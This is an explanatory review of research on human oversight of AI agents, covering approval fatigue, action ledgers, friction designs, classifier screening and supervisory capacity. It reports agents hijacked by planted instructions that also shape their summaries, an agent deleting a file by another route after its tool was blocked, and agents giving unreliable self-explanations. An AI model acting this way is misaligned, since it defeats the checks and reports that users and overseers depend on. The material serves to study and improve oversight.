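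The ledger and the log contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organizing those facts. After statistical adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which includes zero. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory, and they did not preregister it (publicly commit to it in advance). The ledger may be better than a log, but this study doesn't establish that. The evidence that the ledger saves time is slightly stronger, because the interval for the difference of about five seconds just excludes zero.

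Approvals of legitimate proposals fell from 110 of 120 with the short description to 103 with the ledger. This drop would matter more in practice, because half of the proposals in the study were malicious, far more than most operators would meet. If only 10 proposals in 1,000 were malicious, replacing the short description with the ledger would, at the study's rates, stop about three more harmful actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. Each decision would also take about twice as long. The ledger could be worth using for bank transfers but not for calendar invitations.

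The ledger did not help with violations that depended on several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these whether they saw the log or the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a history too much and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

Participants also saw only correct statements, whereas in real use the software has to detect a violation before the ledger can warn the operator. In a separate test without people, the software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. It detected 69 of the 80 cumulative violations in that test, but only 51 when part of the record was missing.

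The same software can block actions without asking anyone. When the agent was a small language model, this reduced how many of 120 attacks ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block the clear cases and sending people the ones where evidence is missing.

All of this assumes that the operator wants to enforce the restriction. Seeing the consequences may not deter someone who is tempted to ignore it, just as the preview in the die-roll task did not lead people to ask for less cheating.

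### When a clearer record makes people overconfident

A better-organized record can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which happened six times. Only three of those participants noticed.

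The second study compared ways of summarizing an agent's finished work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%, although each display came with different questions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because the steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one of them out badly.

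For the third study, the researchers added the list to the full record. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one.

People judged the answers correctly 37 times out of 48 (77.1%) with the new display and 35 times (72.9%) with the original. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The small gain came from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display.

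When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the original. This increase is uncertain because the study was small and the interval for the effect only just excludes zero. Participants found errors about 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the list by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident".

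Hossain and colleagues did not find this problem. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between people's confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better. People scored 0.143 with the ledger and 0.164 with the log, so their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger. This might be because the ledger gave no verdict, or because its statements were always true. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong statements to see whether people catch them.

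### Looking only where the agent looks

Watching an agent work has a different drawback. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites that each contained a dark pattern, a deceptive design that manipulates what people do, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and supervised eight others by watching recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

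Supervision often helped people avoid the traps. With pre-selected settings, for example, they avoided the trap 33% of the time on their own and 80% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 11 people.

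Participants often avoided a trap without recognizing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. Every website in the study contained a trap, so the study can't show how often they would have interrupted a harmless task for the same reason.

Supervising also seemed to narrow people's attention. They reported not noticing any dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices. Eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the website, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

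An interface that announces the next action could have the same effect, because it points the operator to one option. For a choice that is expensive or hard to reverse, the agent could also show alternatives, such as three suitable hotel rooms instead of only the one it prefers. Participants in both studies asked for something like this. Those in the Magentic-UI studies also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps would not show.

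### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

Many operators will read only the agent's summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing all of their agents' work. It adds that the content of these summaries matters however people read them.

A summary comes from the same system the operator is trying to check. If the agent misread a web page, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. If planted instructions have taken over the agent, they can also influence what it tells the operator. In the invoice example, the agent could report that it had prepared the totals as requested. The recorder behind the ledger therefore does not use the agent's account.

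The reasons an agent gives for its choices are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues had to ask OpenAI's agent for its reasons after each task, so it could have made up a plausible explanation. They warn that even reasons an agent writes before acting may not show what led to the decision.

A second program that checks the agent's work helps only partly, because its verdict is also a summary. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited programs that automatically label what an agent did, using made-up arithmetic and chemistry tasks. A label could be correct under the program's rules and still describe the agent's behaviour incompletely or misleadingly. Operators therefore need to be able to open the record behind a label.

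The agent's summary is still useful for deciding where to look, as long as the interface presents it as the agent's claim. Next to "I have prepared the totals for the auditor", the interface could show the first few lines of the attachment, read directly from the file. An operator who expected one line of totals and saw a list of individual invoices would notice the conflict. The interface should show these lines before the operator approves the email, because once it is sent, the auditor has the file.

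## Do approval prompts and added effort make operators more careful?

Showing the first lines of an attachment in an approval prompt helps only if the operator reads them. An operator who has already approved sixty harmless requests that morning may approve the next one without looking. Psychologists call this weakening of attention to a repeated signal habituation, and in people who supervise agents it can lead to approval fatigue.

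### What repetition does to attention

Anthony Vance, Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues studied habituation to computer security warnings in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In their first experiment, people saw warnings repeatedly over five working days while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Attention declined with repetition and recovered at least partly between days. It declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

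The second experiment measured people's behavior over three weeks. Participants saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their mobile devices, and they heeded the warnings less over time. People whose warnings kept changing also became less careful, but much more slowly.

A new colour or layout can make someone look at a prompt again, but it doesn't help them judge whether a command is safe. Vance's group tested warnings that people saw while installing apps, but a programmer who answers dozens of prompts an hour might get used to the changing designs too.

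Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers suggests that attention can fade quickly when people supervise a coding agent. Anthropic reports that testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when to show each tester the command, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

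Even near the start, the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so habituation can't explain most of these approvals. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

### What an approval rate can show

The approval rate is the figure people quote most often as evidence of fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a rate of 93%, and by August 2026 it had reached 97%.

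Careful operators would also have a high approval rate if nearly all the requests were harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are dangerous. An operator who refuses only those ten has an approval rate of 99%, while one who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. An operator at 97% may have refused all ten dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones, or 30 harmless ones and none of the dangerous ones.

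Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they usually have less reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder.

It is also hard to say which requests people should have refused. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some approvals that look careless to an auditor may reflect a different view of the risk.

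A better test is to plant a proposal that is definitely wrong and see whether the operator notices, with the system blocking it before it can take effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, along with recording how long operators take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. Approval times are useful because someone who approves a forty-line script in one second hasn't read it.

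Anthropic's tester study used a planted command, which makes it stronger evidence of poor supervision than the 97%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the actions. An AI model graded the harm. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

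### Programmers move from approving to interrupting

Many programmers stop approving each action as they gain experience with Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

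This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced people catch more errors. An agent that never stops for approval works for longer at a stretch, so there is more to interrupt. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one, and so needs the stop button less. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people already had enough help to carry on alone.

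Other people use settings to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. If a designer adds a prompt to every action, operators may therefore end up turning the prompts off.

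For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they make these decisions, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were all so similar.

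In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This approach is sensible, but the figures are self-reports. It also relies on harmful requests looking dangerous, and many don't.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" twenty times may trust the agent, or may be tired or rushing to meet a deadline. If the software learns from those clicks to allow such actions automatically, it may permanently allow actions that the person approved only out of fatigue or haste.

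### What goes wrong when nobody reads the prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The title refers to "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent act without asking. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

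The researchers found that the approval process contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the user couldn't tell from the prompt what would happen. Some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. One user asked an agent to change one word in a file and got a prompt containing a dense script, with an option to stop asking about that type of command.

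These counts don't measure how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions ran that way without trouble. The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it means the 80 reports alone don't prove extra risk. People are also more likely to post about wiped drives than about small losses.

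Better prompts would address only part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues traced 168 reports to mistakes by the model and 218 to weaknesses in the surrounding software, and many reports fell into more than one group. In some cases, the software stopped the agent from deleting a file with its file tool, and the agent then deleted the file with an ordinary system command.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal another way. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the refusals. A person who denies a request to read the passwords file may mean that the agent should try another file or that it should not use any passwords at all, and a single Deny button doesn't distinguish between the two.

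### Five kinds of friction

Designers can slow operators down in several ways, each of which helps prevent a different mistake. Suppose an agent asks to delete a customer database called "orders-2025".

| What the operator must do | Mistake it might catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Click again to confirm | Pressing the wrong button | Two clicks become one habit |
| Type the database's name | Deleting the wrong database | The operator copies the name from the prompt |
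| Wait 30 seconds | A hasty decision | The operator waits without checking anything |
| Say which database should go before seeing the proposal | Accepting a plausible but wrong suggestion | The operator doesn't know enough to answer |
| Get a second person to agree | A false belief that the second person doesn't share | Each relies on the other to check |

Typing the database's name doesn't help an operator who means to delete "orders-2025" but doesn't know that it still contains unpaid orders. A prompt that shows the number of unpaid orders would help more. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved far fewer malicious proposals when they saw more of the facts, without being forced to slow down.

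The third and fourth rows are examples of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made them wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, another made them choose before seeing it and then let them revise, and a third showed it only if they asked.

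People using these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the design that works best.

The benefit was also greater for people high in "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who dislike such effort may try to avoid it or complete the steps without thinking. The study also concerned one-off advice about food. An operator who has to write down an expected answer before each of an agent's hundred actions would be doing much of the agent's work.

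A newer experiment tested a milder form of commitment, in which people set their rules before the agent starts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, and seven of them went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was away.

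One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

The group that set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 54% for the group with the AI model and 60% for the group that decided everything. After correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the group that decided everything was statistically reliable. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others, so assignment was not fully random.

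People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions one at a time. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved everything by hand. Perhaps having set rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this explanation.

Some of the difference may come from who saw the requests, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the actions they had banned. But this can't explain all of it, because about 60% of all unrequested actions in the rule-setting group went ahead, even counting those that the rules allowed or blocked automatically.

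The second group saw ten requests instead of 18 and should have refused most of them, but its members still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. This is evidence against the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. However, a session of about 11 minutes is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what fewer prompts would do over a working day.

Not every unrequested action was a mistake. Most people in all three groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates were about 32% in the group that decided everything, 40% with the AI model and 61% with standing rules, so the order stays the same. All three groups, including the one that blocked least, reported feeling highly in control.

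### "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency management agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, published its *Report and Recommendations* on the false alert that April. A night-shift supervisor had started an unannounced drill as the day shift arrived, by playing a recording that imitated a call from the US military. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included the words "this is not a drill". One day-shift officer reported hearing only those words and believing the attack was real. Other officers in the room understood that it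 was an exercise.

The officer chose the live alert from a menu. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked yes.

The software showed the same confirmation question before a test as before a real alert, and staff ran both from the same screen. Yes was the right answer during routine tests, so staff could easily have learned to click it without thinking. The first public explanation was that someone had pressed the wrong button. A more specific question, such as "Send a real missile warning to everyone in Hawaii?", might well have helped prevent that kind of mistake.

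But if the officer's account is right, the officer meant to send the alert. A confirmation step checks whether people mean to do something, so someone who believes a missile is coming will say yes to the more specific question too, and will type "MISSILE" if the software requires it. The officer didn't know it was a drill, but colleagues a few steps away did, and the system let one person send the alert without asking any of them.

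The agency also had no correction message ready. It cancelled the alert within about five minutes, which stopped further transmission but did not notify people who had already received the alert that it was false. To send a correction, staff had to work out which type of message they were allowed to use, consult the federal emergency agency and write the text, while people across the state looked for shelter.

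Afterwards, the agency required two qualified officers to log in and validate every alert and every test. It prepared a template for correcting a false alert and decided that supervisors must have advance notice of drills. It also asked the software's supplier for further safeguards.

The two-person rule addresses the cause the FCC described if the second officer forms a separate opinion. If both had misheard the same recording, they might have confirmed each other's mistake. Skitka's two-person crews missed about as many events as people working alone, so adding a second person does not guarantee an independent check. Having the second officer call the military on a known number before agreeing would make the check more independent, but it would take time, and a real missile warning is useful for only a few minutes. The correction template has no downside in a real attack, and it would have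 shortened the false alert whatever had caused it.

### When is an interruption worth it?

The case for a prompt can be put as a rough comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is harmful, *c* the chance that the operator catches it if it is, and *H* the cost of the harm that would remain after any repair. Let *t* be the cost of the operator's time, *w* the chance that they refuse a good action, and *G* the cost of that refusal. A prompt is worth showing when

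*p* × *c* × *H* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *w* × *G*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a shared folder. The chance that this is a mistake is one in 1,000, an operator shown an approval prompt would catch the mistake half the time, and losing the folder would cost £10,000. The prompt then saves £5 on average. If reading it takes 30 seconds of a £30-an-hour employee's time, it costs 25p, so it is well worth showing as long as operators rarely refuse correct deletions.

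If the company can restore the folder from a backup for £50, the same prompt saves only 2.5p on average but costs ten times that. The money would be better spent on making sure the backup works.

Friction therefore suits irreversible actions, where *H* is large, and actions the operator can check, because *c* depends on having something reliable to check against. An operator has a fair chance of spotting a mistake if they can open the folder, but very little chance if they see only "python3 setup.py".

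The prompts should also be rare. Each one uses up attention that the operator will need for the next, so adding a prompt to a harmless action can lower *c* for a dangerous one. Irreversible actions may be few enough to keep prompts rare. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on Anthropic's public API were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would interrupt far less often than one that asks before every command, though the 0.8% is an average over mostly low-risk work, nearly half of it software engineering.

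### Screening before the operator is asked

Automatic screening is attractive when there are too many actions for anyone to read. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own agents, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

At these rates, if an agent took 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, the classifier would block about four of the dangerous actions and about four harmless ones. An operator who reads every prompt but catches only 5% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, would on average stop one dangerous action in every four such runs. The comparison is crude because the figures come from different tests, but the gap is very large.

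Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's August study. Anthropic described the 17% as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. If the user gave that earlier approval without much thought because they were tired, their fatigue weakened the automatic check too.

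The August figures suggest that adding a human check after the classifier may not help much. Testers refused only six of the 116 planted commands that the classifier allowed. A person who saw just a few doubtful actions a day might do better than testers working through a stream of routine prompts, but the results from Yan's second group show that this isn't certain.

### Letting the agent act and keeping a way back

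Another option is to let the agent work freely on changes that aren't yet final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's writes, renames and deletions. The changes look real to the agent, but the original files stay as they were until the user reviews the result and commits it. The agent can't commit its own changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a command did something unexpected, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less.

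With this design, the user makes one decision about actual changes instead of many decisions about commands. "Deleted: last year's contracts" is easier to judge than the command that would delete them. But the final review is also an approval prompt, and people may accept a list of 400 changed files as automatically as they accepted the commands. The experiment with hidden side effects didn't measure how well users review changes.

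Undo also depends on someone noticing the damage. In the public reports where this was known, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% found out later and 8% never did. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Designers therefore have to decide how long to keep old versions. A week may be long enough to recover a deleted folder, but too short to catch a wrong figure in a tax return that nobody opens until April.

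Some effects can't be held back in this way. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved damage that couldn't be fully repaired. A password leak can't be undone, so YoloFS stops an agent from reading protected files until the user agrees. The prompt names the file and the requested action, and appears only when the agent tries to access something sensitive.

An email falls in between. The mail system could hold an agent's messages in an outbox for ten minutes, so the operator could cancel any of them without having to approve each one. This works well when the operator is at the screen and the messages aren't urgent. For the invoice file, where a mistake would expose private data to an outsider, it would be safer to hold the message until the operator had opened the attachment.

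## How many agents and requests can one person supervise?

An operator can check one agent's messages before they are sent. With twenty agents, some messages will go out before anyone checks them, so a company needs to estimate how many agents one person can supervise.

Robot researchers already have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, *NT*, which is how long an operator can leave it alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator then needs to put things right. Fan-out, *N*, is the number of robots one person can run at once:

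*N* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it works, the operator can help ten others, so one person can supervise *N* = 300/30 + 1 = 11 robots. If each intervention takes 45 seconds, *N* falls to about 7.7, or seven whole robots.

The number depends heavily on the machine. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* (2004) that a car needs almost constant attention, so nobody can drive two at once, whereas a factory robot may run for months after a day of setup. Search-and-rescue robots seem to be closer to the car. In *Plan or not* (2014), fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, was 2.30 for robots that could plan their own actions and 1.66 for robots that couldn't, which rounds down to two robots with planning and one without.

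### Why eleven is too many

Supervising 11 of the warehouse robots would take up all of an operator's time, because each robot needs 30 seconds out of every 330. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit the operator to seven robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence, in a computer simulation, that operators may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity.

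Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what is wrong and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. If every robot added two seconds to each intervention, an intervention would take 44 seconds with seven robots, and the operator couldn't take on an eighth.

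Robots also have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time, *WT*, to the formula:

*N* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

In the warehouse, an average wait of 30 seconds would cut the fan-out from 11 to six. To measure actual waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Operators were doing nothing else while problems went unnoticed, so being too busy can't directly explain those longer waits.

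Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version of the display. The drop was 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so some of the difference between versions may be due to differences between the people.

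The formula also works best when robots need help one at a time. If all 11 warehouse robots lose their network connection together, the last one waits 300 seconds for help. Software agents may be especially prone to failing together, because a whole group can depend on the same model, login or website. If the agents stop safely, the delay only slows the work, but a machine that keeps moving may do damage before the supervisor can respond.

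Neglect time is especially hard to measure for an AI agent. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it finished or got stuck. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because they stepped in early when they saw trouble coming and didn't trust the robots with long tasks. Likewise, an agent that runs for an hour without asking a question may have gone wrong after five minutes.

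Fan-out also depends on how fast operators respond but doesn't account for how well they decide. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people decided about twice as fast with the short description as with the ledger. If each agent worked for 300 seconds between requests, their median times would give a fan-out of 19 with the description and 10 with the ledger. But they also approved more than twice as many malicious proposals with the description, so a company that chose the prompt with the higher fan-out would get the less safe one.

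### How many alarms can a control room handle?

Refineries and chemical plants limit how often alarms may interrupt an operator. One reason is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body, published guidance on alarms in 1999. The guidance treats a long-term average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for one operator, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 similarly treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable, about 300 as the most an operator can manage, and more than ten in ten minutes as a flood.

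These limits allow time for an operator to notice an alarm, find its cause, act and check the result. They also draw on experience in working plants and on what operators told researchers. They are a consensus among practitioners, not a threshold established by experiment. A plant whose alarms are hard to diagnose may need a lower limit.

Ten agents that each ask for approval once an hour would exceed this standard's acceptable rate of about six interruptions an hour, though not its maximum of about 12. A single coding agent that asks before most commands could exceed both. The comparison is loose because a plant alarm should mean that something is wrong, while most approval requests concern harmless actions. That makes each request quicker to answer but also encourages approval fatigue.

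### A model in which more review is less safe

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, models how reviewer fatigue could affect an approval system. In the model, software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. If that person never tired or made mistakes, reviewing everything would be safest.

In the model, the reviewer's reliability *r*, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on *n*, the number of actions reviewed so far:

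*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. If it is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After 45 reviews the chance of catching one has fallen to 60%, and from 65 onwards it stays at 20%.

The paper applies this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which its author had labelled as needing approval or blocking. When the reviewer sees few actions, the software lets dangerous ones through, and when the reviewer sees nearly all of them, fatigue makes the reviewer miss dangerous ones. Safety therefore rises and then falls as the share of actions reviewed increases, peaking somewhere below 100%.

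| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An extra review can do more harm than good if the reviewer is getting tired. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions, and the software sends one more request that has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Reviewing it prevents 0.008 dangerous actions on average. But suppose it also tires the reviewer enough to lower the chance of catching a later dangerous action by 2 percentage points. If at least one dangerous action is still to come, the extra review lets through more dangerous actions than it prevents, on average.

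This is a simulation with no human reviewers. As the paper acknowledges, the peak results directly from assuming that reviewers tire as they work, and the rate of decline was not fitted to data from people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on, and people's attention in Vance's study partly recovered between days. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, so the percentages in the table don't apply to ordinary work.

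Yan's experiment also gives some reason for doubt, because people who saw 10 requests were no more careful than people who saw 18, although the session was short. A company would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a day to find out whether there is a peak and where it is.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Operators can also lose concentration when they have almost nothing to do. *Vigilance and Target Detection* traces research on this problem to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they kept watch, despite their training and obvious motivation.

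The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested people on a simulated radar display after the Royal Air Force asked for help. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

These times do not apply to every screen. In one group of experiments, people who watched six to 36 sources at once missed signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all over several hours. In another experiment, watching three displays made performance start to decline almost immediately.

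Researchers also disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes three possibilities. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop paying attention for a while. Reluctance can be rational, because someone who expects frequent problems and sees hardly any will learn to demand stronger evidence before reporting one.

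Remedies for the decline are better established. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes reduced it markedly. People also miss more signals when background events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A log that scrolls through every routine step may therefore make a rare bad step harder to catch.

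*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes failures in automated driving and military surveillance that are similar to those in laboratory studies. It gives these examples in response to critics who suspect that laboratories create the decline by making people do tedious, artificial tasks. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on drivers who supervise partly automated cars. These drivers commonly responded to emergencies more slowly the longer they had been driving, and more slowly than people who drove manually.

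*Mind the road*, a driving-simulator study, found no significant overall effect of time on response speed in a hazard-detection task, but responses slowed slightly over time with automation and stayed fairly steady in manual driving. Giving an operator fewer agents may therefore not be enough to keep them attentive, because one very reliable agent can leave them with too little to do.

### Does automation take away the skill to step in?

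A break restores attention but not a faded skill, which needs practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes this practice. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator must then handle an unusual situation, which takes more skill than routine work.

People keep the skills for running a process by hand by using them, and they learn how the process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants could rely on what they had learned while running the plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Operators of a very reliable system get the least practice, so their training may require the most spending.

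In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence or consider alternatives, and beginners may never learn to do the work. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on operators' approvals, and tired operators approve anything that reads fluently, the agents will learn to produce plans that read smoothly but are hard to check.

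This is a position paper, and it doesn't demonstrate the loop. Some of its evidence for lost skill is also indirect. For example, it cites a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the study doesn't show what they could later do without one.

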